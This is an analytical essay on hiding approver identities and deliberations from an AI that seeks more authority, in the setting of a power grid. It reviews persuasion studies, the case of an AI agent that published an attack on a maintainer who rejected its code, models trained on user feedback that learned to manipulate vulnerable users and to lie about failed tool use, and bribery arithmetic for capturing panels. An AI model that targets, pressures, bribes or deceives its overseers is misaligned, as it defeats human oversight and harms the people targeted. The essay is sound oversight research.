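# Hiding approver identities and deliberations from the AI seeking authority

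## What would be hidden from the AI, and the argument for hiding it

Hiding approvers is a proposed safeguard for when an AI system asks for more authority. A group of people decides whether to grant it, and the AI learns their decision but not who they are, how each of them voted or why. The group's membership also changes often. The aim is to stop the AI from studying the approvers and trying to influence them one at a time. Some courts similarly conceal jurors' names, and some journals conceal reviewers' names.

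For example, an AI system might run a regional power grid. It can reroute power by itself, but an engineer must sign off before it disconnects a line, because disconnecting one may save the rest of the network from an overload and may also cut power to a hospital. The AI now asks for permission to disconnect lines without prior sign-off. This is the *request*. An *approver* is a person whose consent counts toward granting it. The utility has a *pool* of 60 people who could serve as approvers, and it randomly draws three of them to form the *panel* for this request. Two of the three must consent.

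### Where the AI could learn something

Sixty people can form 34,220 panels of three. When the AI submits its request, it should have no reason to favour any one panel, though each later step can give it a reason to.

The AI chooses when to submit its request and how to word it. If it submits at three in the morning and gets an answer within the hour, the approvers were probably on night duty. The utility then has to notify three people, and an AI that runs the utility's equipment may well have access to its calendars or mail. If three engineers' afternoon meetings are all cancelled at once, the AI could reasonably guess that they are the panel.

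Approvers also reveal something about their training when they ask questions, such as what happens when a protective relay reports a false fault, and their phrasing reveals a little more. The AI learns nothing from the deliberation itself if the notes and recordings are kept on machines it can't read, but it does learn from the answer. "Granted" is consistent with four combinations of the three votes: all in favour, or any one of the three against. A published count of 3–0, however, reveals every individual vote to anyone who knows the panel. Conditions attached to the grant show what somebody worried about, and a long delay suggests that the panel disagreed. The AI can use all of this when it files its next request.

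A useful measure at each step is the *anonymity set*: the people who, given all the AI knows, could still be a particular approver. It starts at 60 for every seat. If only six people in the pool understand protective relays, the relay question cuts the set for whoever asked it to about six. (The bare count can flatter the arrangement. If one of the six is 90% likely to be the person, the other five give that person little cover.)

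The AI can also benefit from *linkability*, its ability to tell that two decisions came from the same approver, even without a name. If someone on the March panel and someone on the June panel ask the same odd question about relay timing, the AI can guess that they are the same person. It can then keep a file on what worked with that person and what didn't, without ever learning who it is. Random draws make repeats fairly common, since two successive panels from a pool of 60 share at least one member about one time in seven.

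### Five things to hide, and from whom

An institution can hide some facts about a panel and publish others, so the word "anonymous" is too imprecise here. The Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, does both. Its bylaws make the names of all members public. For a standard case, its staff assign five members at random, subject to availability and eligibility, and the Board withholds the names of those five for their safety. They deliberate in private. The Board then publishes the decision with its reasons, including any dissent.

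| Hidden item | What the AI could do with it | What the Oversight Board tells the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Look people up, then write to them, bribe them or threaten them | Names of all members, but not of the panelists in a case |
| Size and make-up of the panel | Work out how many people it has to win over, and of what kind | Five members, at least one from the region that the content mainly affects |
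| Individual votes | Concentrate on the waverer, or punish the person who refused | Dissenting views, without the panelists' names |
| Reasons | Answer the objection that decided the matter, or disguise the defect behind it | Reasons, with each decision |
| Who served before | Build a record on each person across requests | No names of panelists with the decisions |

The regional rule reveals a little about who is on a panel. In a case about Sub-Saharan Africa, anyone with the public list of members knows that at least one panelist is among the few members from that region. The Board's rules also don't establish how well the secrecy holds, and the Board adopted them to keep its members safe, not to guard against a persuader that can read everything a member ever published. They do establish that a body can give full reasons without naming its panelists.

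For the grid, the hardest decision is whether to hide the approvers' reasons. If they reject a plan because a false relay signal could black out the hospital, the AI needs to know that to fix the fault. But once it knows, it could instead learn to write requests in which the fault doesn't show.

Keeping any of these things secret from the AI more or less requires keeping them secret from the public, since an AI that reads the web will see whatever the utility publishes. Secrecy toward the public isn't enough, though, because the AI may be able to see the utility's calendars, which the public can't. Approvers might also be hidden from one another, so that one whom the AI has won over can't identify the other two, but they would then lose the chance to argue face to face. The appointing body, the office that keeps the pool and draws the panels, can hardly avoid knowing who the approvers are,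 since someone has to check for conflicts of interest and pay them. It might keep a *sealed register*, a record of who decided what that a court or auditor can open but the AI cannot. The other precautions would protect very little if the same AI also ran the office's payroll.

### The argument in four premises

1. Knowing the individual approvers helps an AI influence them. "What an AI gains by knowing who decides" tests this premise.
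2. Hiding the approvers removes much of that help. "How secrecy changes the cost of swaying a panel" and "Rotating approvers" test it.
3. The AI cannot work out what the arrangement hides. "Working out identities from indirect signals" tests it, and the material on rotation bears on it too, because of linkability.
4. The cost to the quality and accountability of decisions is smaller than the gain. "Anonymous juries and anonymous judges", "Anonymous reviewers in science" and "Keeping votes and reasons confidential" test it.

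Premises 1 and 2 are different claims. An AI may sway a panel partly by *tailoring* (fitting an argument to what it knows about the person who will hear it) and partly with arguments that work on nearly anyone. Hiding the panel affects only tailoring. If most of the AI's influence comes from arguments that work on nearly anyone, the safeguard can achieve little even if premise 1 is true.

Some evidence on how people decide about permissions partly supports hiding approvers' records. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether users will let an AI agent have their data. It was right 66.9% of the time with no record of a user's earlier choices, and one to four past decisions improved that by 10.8%, which favours hiding past votes and breaking linkability. But the study also found that people's choices depended strongly on the context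 of the communication and stayed consistent within a context across groups of users, so an AI that understands the situation can predict a fair amount about a stranger. The figures don't transfer to a panel of grid engineers, because the users were deciding about their own data and because predicting a decision is easier than changing it. But it may also be true of such a panel that the situation allows a fair amount of prediction and a person's record improves it.

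A comment posted with *Human-AI Complementarity*, an essay on human oversight of AI by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, raises a harder version of this worry. The commenter treats a reviewing committee as a physical system and argues that an AI good at predicting such systems could forecast the committee's response to a proposal before anyone meets. The commenter wanted the AI to use the forecast as feedback, but an AI that sought only approval could use it to test a thousand drafts. It would need a decent model of the reviewer pool, but no names. The random draw gives some protection, because the AI can't know which three of the 60 will read the draft and has to choose wording that does well on average. How much protection is an empirical question, and the comment offers an argument but no measurements.

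Premise 3 seems most likely to weaken with time, because the leaks in the grid example (timing, phrasing, calendars) stay about the same while the systems that could read them improve. Premise 4 compares fewer captured approvals with having approvers whom nobody can blame or check for bias, and these have no common unit. Hiding identities also has a practical drawback. If a panel's answer arrives unsigned, the machinery that carries it out needs some other proof that a real panel gave it.

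### Why the AI need not be hostile

None of the four premises requires the AI to want power or resent its overseers. Suppose the grid AI's developer trains it partly on whether people approve its requests. Training then reinforces whatever the AI did before each approval. If cautious wording works on one approver and bold wording on another, and the AI can tell from some cue which of them is reading, training will reinforce matching the wording to the cue. Without the cue, training can only favor wording that works across the pool of approvers.

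Something close to this has happened in simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users brought personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users had traits that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned, without being told to manipulate anyone, to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour while behaving properly with everyone else.

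The model didn't know these users' names and relied on cues in the context it had about each one, so hiding names alone would be a weak form of the safeguard. The cues were probably plainer than a real approver's, because language models played the users and a second model had been asked to write the cues into their backgrounds. The result is old and comes from a small model, but it shows the mechanism working without hostile intent.

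The same experiments also show a limit to what hiding identities can prevent. In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It could tell this lie without knowing anything about the individual user, because none of the users could see the failure. A grid AI that learned to understate the risk of a blackout would fool a hidden panel as easily as a known one.

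Asking approvers to watch for requests tailored to them may not help much. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. An approver who doesn't notice the tailoring sees only a request that suits them, so they have nothing to report. This is a reason to limit what the AI can see, in addition to any training for approvers.

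### Where identity falls in a map of the overseer's weaknesses

Security specialists have begun to list the ways of attacking the human side of oversight. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, treat human oversight as if it were an IT application and run a standard threat analysis on it. Five of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They start from four requirements that earlier research set for effective oversight:

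- epistemic access: the overseer understands the AI system and the consequences of stepping in;
- causal power: the overseer can actually change what the system does;
- self-control: the overseer's actions are their own;
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

Ditz and colleagues then match each attack to the requirement it threatens. Coercion undermines self-control because someone else then determines what the overseer does, and bribery undermines fitting intentions. Attackers can also use social engineering, such as phishing, to steal the overseer's login credentials. Ditz and colleagues count this as a threat to self-control too, since the thief can then act under the overseer's name. They say an AI agent could also do this if it got the credentials through poorly secured tools, which would let it approve its own actions and bypass the human.

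The assets that Ditz and colleagues want to protect include credentials, user data and confidentiality, but they don't list the overseer's identity separately. A list of approvers would fit under confidentiality, where they mention interventions and decision protocols. Their countermeasures are intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency, staff training and red teaming (hiring people to test the system by attacking it). Staff training is the only one they direct against bribery, coercion and social engineering, and none of them hides or rotates the overseers.

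They call their list a minimal set and a starting point, so the gap doesn't mean they reject hiding. An attacker has to know whom to bribe or coerce, so hiding approvers' identities would defend against both attacks. Judged by the four requirements, keeping approvers at a distance from the AI protects their self-control and their intentions but may damage their epistemic access, because people understand a system better when they can question it freely. The grid panel that asks no follow-up questions leaks nothing, but it may not understand what it is approving.

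### No direct test so far

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the whole arrangement. In such a test, an AI trained or instructed to win approval would submit the same mix of sound and unsound requests to human panels it knows and human panels it doesn't, and researchers would count how many unsound requests each kind of panel approved. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, researchers had not even tested scenarios in which a model manipulates people to disable oversight.

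Research on approval mostly looks at one person deciding alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant supervised an AI assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Some participants allowed or denied each action, some let the assistant ask when it was unsure, and some wrote standing rules in advance. The study compares these ways of giving consent and has no panel of approvers whose identities or deliberations could be hidden from the AI.

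*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) comes closer. One AI agent submits something for approval, such as a product feature that must be checked against European data protection law, and a second AI agent reviews it. In the baseline condition, the applicant follows the standard process and accepts the decision. In the others, its goal is to get approval and "do whatever it takes", by persuasion, deception or coercion, with extra tools for coercion. The reviewer is a single AI with a fixed role, and its instructions stay the same across these conditions. Only the applicant's goal and tools differ. A test of hiding would have to vary what the applicant knows about whoever decides.

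## What an AI gains by knowing who decides

An AI that knows who sits on a panel can argue better by tailoring what it writes to each approver, or it can pressure them with bribes, threats or public attacks. Premise 1 covers both. Researchers have tested tailored arguments on tens of thousands of people, and the gain from tailoring is mostly small. The evidence on pressure is much thinner, and much of it comes from one incident in February 2026, when an AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

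### What a file on the listener adds

Tailoring looks strongest in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an experiment in which 900 people had short, multi-round debates. The experimenters randomly varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2023), whether the opponent had sociodemographic data about the participant, and whether the topic was one on which people hold weak, moderate or strong opinions. This made 12 conditions, averaging 75 people each. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time.

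Two equally good debaters would each come out ahead 50% of the time, so this is a clear advantage, though its size is uncertain. GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of higher agreement after the debate by 81.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. That interval corresponds to winning between about 56% and about 72% of the debates that had a winner.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found much less. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with a language model instructed to change their minds. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

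For a random part of the sample, the AI also had information about the person. In the simplest version, the experimenters gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In two other versions, they added nine further facts, such as age, education, party and trust in AI, and used them to train either the persuading model or a second model that picked the most promising of several draft replies. On average, having the information increased the AI's effect on opinions by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version in any of the experiments gained more than one point. The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the personal information accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

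Hackenburg and colleagues measured other ways of making an AI more persuasive on the same scale, and most of them did more:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with one just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
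| A second model that picks the most persuasive draft (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 and 3.60, with two different models |
| A later version of the model GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 64.4% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without the data. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI that had the information with one that didn't. Hiding a panel likewise removes the AI's information about the approvers but doesn't replace the AI with a human, so 0.43 points is closer to the relevant number for judging the safeguard.

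The studies also use different measures. A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a decisive one and leaves out ties, so a shift of a point or two on a 100-point scale could decide many debates between otherwise even opponents. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overstate it, and 75 people per condition is small compared with tens of thousands. Information about the listener may also help a model less if it already argues well from facts. These explanations could all be true, and nobody has separated them by running both designs on the same people, but the difference in what each study compared probably explains most of the gap between their results.

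Neither sample closely resembles a panel of grid engineers. The participants gave opinions on public questions and had little at stake, whereas an approver makes a technical decision and may have to face the consequences of a blackout. The file may also have held the wrong information. To persuade a relay specialist, an AI would want to know which objection she raised last time and what answered it. Her age and party would be of little use. The closest information in the experiments was the participant's own explanation of their view, which added no more than the other information in the file.

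One result suggests that a person's past answers are less useful for influencing them than a profile. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation of opinion change in groups, giving the model only a user's previous response changed opinions little. Giving it a characteristic such as religious belief had a stronger effect when the model took an agreeable or disagreeable stance. If real approvers were like this, hiding names would matter more than hiding votes. But the paper presents this as a hypothesis for further work, and a simulation is weak evidence about engineers. Past choices helped predict users' permission decisions in the data-access study described earlier, though predicting a decision is easier than changing it.

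### Arguments that work without a file

Knowledge of the listener contributes little to these systems' persuasiveness, which Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to the volume of information the systems present. They gave the models eight different instructions on how to persuade, and the most effective was to present facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change.

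Two of the less successful instructions depended on the listener. One told the model to connect its position to the audience's core moral values, and the other told it to draw out the person's own views before arguing. Both did significantly worse than the plain instruction. So in these experiments, paying more attention to the particular person was sometimes a less effective way to use nine minutes than listing facts.

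When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, a fact-checking model rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the conversations that the researchers picked out as likely to be the most persuasive, the AI moved opinions by 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to fabricate information didn't significantly change how persuasive it was. Someone therefore has to check the statements in a request, whether or not the utility hides the panel.

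Later experiments show how strong this general ability has become. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which either an AI or a human tried to persuade someone by text. They instructed the AI to provide information, the method that had worked best in the earlier experiments. The humans included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

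The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how well each of their conversations had gone, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any moment. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness didn't improve by a statistically significant amount, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

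When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI without those limits wrote 294 words almost instantly.

This suggests that if a utility wants to weaken the AI's arguments themselves, limiting the length of its requests looks more promising than hiding the panel. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one, nearly ten times what an AI lost in the 2025 experiments when it had no file on its listener. The ratio is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. A length limit would also have a drawback, since a proper safety case for disconnecting power lines may need forty pages.

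Expertise may give the approvers some protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points with people who knew more. These figures don't measure the AI's total effect, but they suggest that choosing knowledgeable approvers would narrow its advantage over humans without removing it. The advantage also extended beyond opinions, since in the last experiment the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

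Anonymity doesn't prevent any of this. An AI that can outargue a debating champion in front of a stranger doesn't need to know the panel members' names to persuade them, so premise 1 is only slightly true for this kind of influence.

### The cost of a wrong guess

An AI that doesn't know who its approvers are can still guess. It may infer from the wording of a question that the approver is an older engineer with a background in relays, and write for that person. Whether this helps the AI depends on how much it gains from a right guess and loses from a wrong one.

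Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured both in two experiments with 658 and 642 people in the United States. Participants saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and others suited the opposite sort of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

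In the first experiment, the right profile brought in no significantly larger donations than a generic post, and the wrong profile brought in less. The second experiment came out differently:

| Second experiment | Generic | Right profile | Wrong profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the bonus given to each post, AI and human writers together | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Rated persuasiveness of the AI's posts, from 1 to 7 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
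| Engagement with the AI's posts, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

When people rated the AI's posts, those tailored to the right profile did no better than generic ones, and those tailored to the wrong profile did clearly worse. The first experiment had the same pattern. Human-written posts showed no such drop in persuasiveness ratings. The AI may have followed the profile more closely than the human writers did, making a mismatch more obvious.

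The donation results are less reassuring. In the second experiment, a right guess raised donations by 2.6 percentage points of the bonus and a wrong one lowered them by 0.1, so an AI that cared only about donations should have guessed even if it was nearly always wrong. A panel vote is an action, and in that respect it is more like a donation than a rating. On this evidence, the risk of guessing wrong is a deterrent, but not a reliable one.

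Two features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to approvers. The wrong profiles were wrong about everything, while a real guess would usually be partly right. An AI that has narrowed the anonymity set to six relay specialists knows the approver's speciality even if it picks the wrong one of the six. Also, a donor who sees a clumsy post scrolls past it, but an approver who notices that a request seems written for someone else might distrust the whole request. Nobody has measured how often approvers would notice.

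A panel also makes it somewhat harder for the AI to tailor its wording, even when it knows every approver's name. If three approvers read the same document, wording that suits one may put off the other two. Knowing the names helps the AI most when it can write to each approver separately.

### What an unnamed approver reveals by talking

So far, "tailoring" has meant using information that the AI had before the conversation began. But in the 2025 experiments, even the AI without a file could read and respond to everything the participant wrote during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a file adds to a live exchange, not how much the AI learned from the exchange itself.

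The comparison with written messages gives a rough upper limit on how much the AI gains by adapting to its listener. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another. Replacing the conversation with the message would therefore have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 30%, compared with about 5% for taking away the file. Adapting can account for only part of that 30%, because a conversation also has room for many more facts. Even so, whether approvers talk to the AI probably matters more than whether it has their names.

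*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, gives examples of a model adapting its arguments to what people reveal about themselves. In one conversation, the other person mentioned being a "lab tech". The model took this as a sign of a scientific mindset and recast the disagreement as a matter of separating metaphor from reality. In another, someone complained that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The model inferred that practical points would work better than principles, and switched to discussing what protest achieves. More general replies often did worse, even when they scored well for quality. These cases are hand-picked, so they illustrate the process but don't show how large the effect is.

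The same thing could happen in the grid panel even if no one gives a name. An approver who asks about false relay signals reveals what worries her, and the AI's next answer will address that worry. This is hard to object to, because a good answer would address it too.

An approver who meets the AI by voice or video may reveal more than words. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people talk to a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset while it argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. Participants didn't know this during the first two conversations. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all conversations, people moved towards its position in 25 of 47 with the data and 12 of 46 without.

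This effect is much larger than any that Hackenburg and colleagues found for a file, but it should be treated with considerable caution. With 24 participants, the estimates are imprecise. Only the chatbot with the data was also instructed to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the data and the instructions. A preliminary test suggests that the two work together. Judges noticed adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when a model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the data.

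Halfway through the session, Wei and colleagues told the participants about the sensing. The gap in rated persuasiveness then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that the sensing had less effect on their opinions. Because the announcement always came at the same point, tiredness or practice could also explain the change in ratings. If the result holds up, telling approvers that an AI may be reading them would make them rate it as less persuasive without protecting them much. Few approvers will wear headsets at hearings, and written questions would remove the problem.

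The remaining source of material is memory of earlier requests, which linkability makes possible. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied a similar setup, but for relationship advice rather than persuasion. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations in one group, received a summary of a long questionnaire in another, and started from nothing each day in the third. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated contact than on what it knew about the person, but personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

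For approvers, the effect of repeated contact may matter more. An engineer who works with the grid AI every day will already have an opinion of it when she joins the panel, and hiding her identity from the AI won't change that opinion.

### Pressure on someone who said no

Persuasion works fairly well on a stranger, but *targeting* requires the AI to know who the approver is. Targeting means directing persuasion, bribes, threats or public attacks at a particular approver. The clearest example so far comes from open-source software.

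Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which has about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into the code, so his role was close to an approver's, except that his name was on every decision. In February 2026, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make matplotlib faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on a user's computer and on the internet with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project required a human to take responsibility for new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for new programmers to practice on.

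The agent then published an article on its blog with Shambaugh's name in the title. It had searched his past contributions to matplotlib and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy. As Mossdorf reports in *WTF*, a news story for the German site heise, the agent complained that its 36% speed-up was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25% speed-up was fine. It called him insecure and said he was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the agent also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. A day later, the agent published an apology.

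The attack didn't change the decision. The maintainers later concluded that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth including, so they would have refused it anyway. But Shambaugh's impression is that about a quarter of the online comments he happened to read took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The damage also spread when the news site Ars Technica covered the story with AI-invented quotations attributed to him. It later withdrew the article.

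We can learn little from Shambaugh's resistance about how other approvers would cope. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers, he understood at once that he was dealing with a machine, and he had several hours free that day to write a reply. He thinks the same attack would work today "against the right person". An approver with a secret, or with an employer who dislikes publicity, might have let the change through.

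### How far the agent acted by itself

It is uncertain whether the agent decided on the attack by itself. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reprints two later posts by Shambaugh, who worked out from the agent's public activity that it had operated day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was almost certainly doing the writing and posting. But the record can't show whether somebody sent the agent an instruction during those hours.

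The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said the whole thing was a kind of social experiment. They said they had mostly left the agent alone, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. As published, one sentence of the statement says they did tell the agent what to say, but a "not" is probably missing. The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which describes the agent as a programming god and tells it not to stand down when it is right. Both the operator and the agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down was added.

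Nobody can verify the statement, and whoever wrote it had an obvious interest in playing down their own part. Shambaugh puts the probability at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. 404 Media was more doubtful. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, it wrote of an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that people had been posing as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents.

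The doubt matters a great deal for estimating how often AI agents attack people unprompted, but less for deciding whether to hide approvers. In all three of Shambaugh's versions of events, the attack used his name and public record, and an agent or operator without those would have had to write a different article.

### What hiding the name would have changed

If the refusal had come from "the matplotlib maintainers" instead of a named person, the agent could still have quoted the project's rules and complained that it turns away AI contributors, since that was the stated reason. But it couldn't have used Shambaugh's own contributions as proof of hypocrisy or speculated about his insecurities, and nobody would have found the article by searching for his name. The criticism would have fallen on the project as a whole, which is easier to bear than criticism aimed at one person.

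Matplotlib could hardly hide its approvers, because anyone can look up who has contributed to an open-source project, and a determined agent could attack every maintainer in turn or pick one at random. A utility's pool of 60 approvers is easier to conceal, but the secrecy has to last. The attack on Shambaugh came after he had decided, and it was visible to other maintainers who may one day have to refuse an AI. If approvers expect their names to come out a year later, they may be cautious about refusing now.

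Blackmail depends even more on knowing the individual, because the blackmailer needs a particular person's secret. Shambaugh mentions simulations that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which AI models threatened to reveal extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also reported on pressure on a real maintainer.

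For pressure, then, logic supports premise 1, but only a little data does. General skill at arguing can't replace knowing who the approver is when an AI tries to pressure them, so pressure is a better reason to hide a panel than anything in the persuasion experiments.

Hiding the panel doesn't stop every kind of pressure, though. Without knowing who the approvers are, the grid AI could still tell the whole panel that a refusal will make blackouts more likely. If the AI also controls the equipment, it may be able to make the warning come true. Only limits on what it can do to the grid in the meantime would protect the panel from that.

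## How secrecy changes the cost of swaying a panel

Premise 2 is that hiding the approvers removes much of the advantage an AI gets from knowing them. Nobody has measured this on a real panel, so the best evidence comes from arithmetic and economic theory. We can count the possible panels an AI would have to guess among when choosing whom to target. Economists have also modelled bribing a hidden committee and persuading someone whose standards the persuader doesn't know. These models give exact numbers, but each makes at least one assumption that looks doubtful for an AI.

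### Guessing who is on the panel

Suppose the grid AI can sway any six people it chooses. If it knows who the three panel members are, it needs to sway only two of them and is certain to win. If it knows only the pool of 60, it has to pick six people from the pool, and it wins only if at least two of them are on the panel.

Of the 34,220 possible panels, 810 contain exactly two of the six (15 possible pairs, each with one of the 54 other people), and 20 contain three. So 830 panels, or 2.4%, contain at least two of the six. Secrecy cuts the AI's chance from certainty to about one in forty.

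This protection fades if the AI can sway more people or narrow down who the approvers might be:

| People the AI sways | Anonymity set | Chance of holding two of the three seats | Chance of holding all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 60 | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 60 | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 60 | 50% | 11.9% |
| 6 | 12 | 50% | 9.1% |

Swaying 12 people instead of six roughly quadruples the AI's chance of winning, because it needs two of the three approvers to be people it has swayed. An AI that can sway half the pool wins half the time, so secrecy protects little once swaying people is easy. In the last row, a leak lets the AI rule out 48 people and pick its six from the remaining 12, which gives it the same chance as swaying 30 people without a leak. Requiring all three approvers to consent would lower the AI's chance in every row, though a single overcautious approver could then block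 a sound request.

Secrecy also forces the AI to approach more people, any of whom may report it, an advantage the table leaves out. Suppose each person has an independent 10% chance of reporting an approach. An AI that approaches two known panel members then has an 81% chance of going unreported, while one that approaches 30 people has a 4% chance. For this to work, everyone in the pool, including people who aren't on the current panel, needs to know where to report an approach.

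The weakest assumption is that the AI can sway anyone it picks. Suppose instead that six people in the pool have debts or secrets the AI can exploit, and that the other 54 can't be swayed. Then even an AI that knows who is on the panel wins only if the draw seats two of those six, which again has a probability of 2.4%. In that case the random draw provides all the protection and hiding the names adds nothing. A real pool probably falls in between, with a few people who are easy to sway and many who are hard but not impossible to sway. The more its members differ in this way, the more of the protection comes from the draw rather than from secrecy.

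### Making bribes unprofitable

Counting panels doesn't explain how many people an AI would find it worthwhile to sway. That depends on what approval is worth to it and what each person costs. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, model this for bribes. They assume that every expert on a committee sees the true value of a proposal, so one honest expert would always decide correctly, and any further members serve only to make bribery expensive. Applied to the grid, their model has these quantities:

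- *v* is what approval is worth to the AI.
- *s* is what the request is really worth to society. It can lie anywhere from −*S* to *S* with equal probability, and approvers should refuse if it is negative. They can see *s*, but the AI can't.
- *b* is the bribe that the AI promises an approver, payable if the request succeeds.
- *α* is an approver's corruptibility, meaning how much a unit of bribe counts for them relative to a unit of social value. The AI doesn't know any individual's *α*, but it knows how *α* varies across the pool and that the average is *μ*.
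- *n* is the number of people on the panel, and *N* is the number in the pool.
- *μₙ* is the expected corruptibility of the least corruptible of *n* approvers.

An approver consents if *s* + *αb* is above zero. Suppose there is only one approver and the AI knows her name. Without a bribe, she consents to half of all requests. A small bribe makes her also accept slightly harmful requests, down to *s* = −*αb*, which raises the chance of approval by *μb*/2*S* on average. This increase is worth *μbv*/2*S* to the AI, while the bribe costs it about *b*/2, because it also pays for the half of its requests that she would have approved anyway. The AI therefore gains from bribing her whenever *μv*/*S* is greater than 1.

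Now let *μv*/*S* be 25, so that a lone named approver is well worth bribing. The utility could respond by naming a larger panel and requiring all its members to consent. The AI then has to split its money *n* ways, and the outcome depends on the least corruptible member. Bribery stops paying when

*μₙ*/*n* ≤ *S*/*v*.

If corruptibility follows an exponential distribution, with many fairly honest people and a few very corruptible ones, then *μₙ* = *μ*/*n*. The condition becomes *n*² ≥ *μv*/*S*, or *n*² ≥ 25, so a named panel of five is enough.

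The utility could also use a single approver and keep her identity secret. If the AI bribes *m* people from the pool, it reaches the right one with probability *m*/*N*. It has to pay all *m* of them if the request succeeds, since it can't tell which of them decided. On average, only 1/*N* of the money goes to the person who matters, and bribery stops paying when *μ*/*N* ≤ *S*/*v*, or

*N* ≥ *μv*/*S*.

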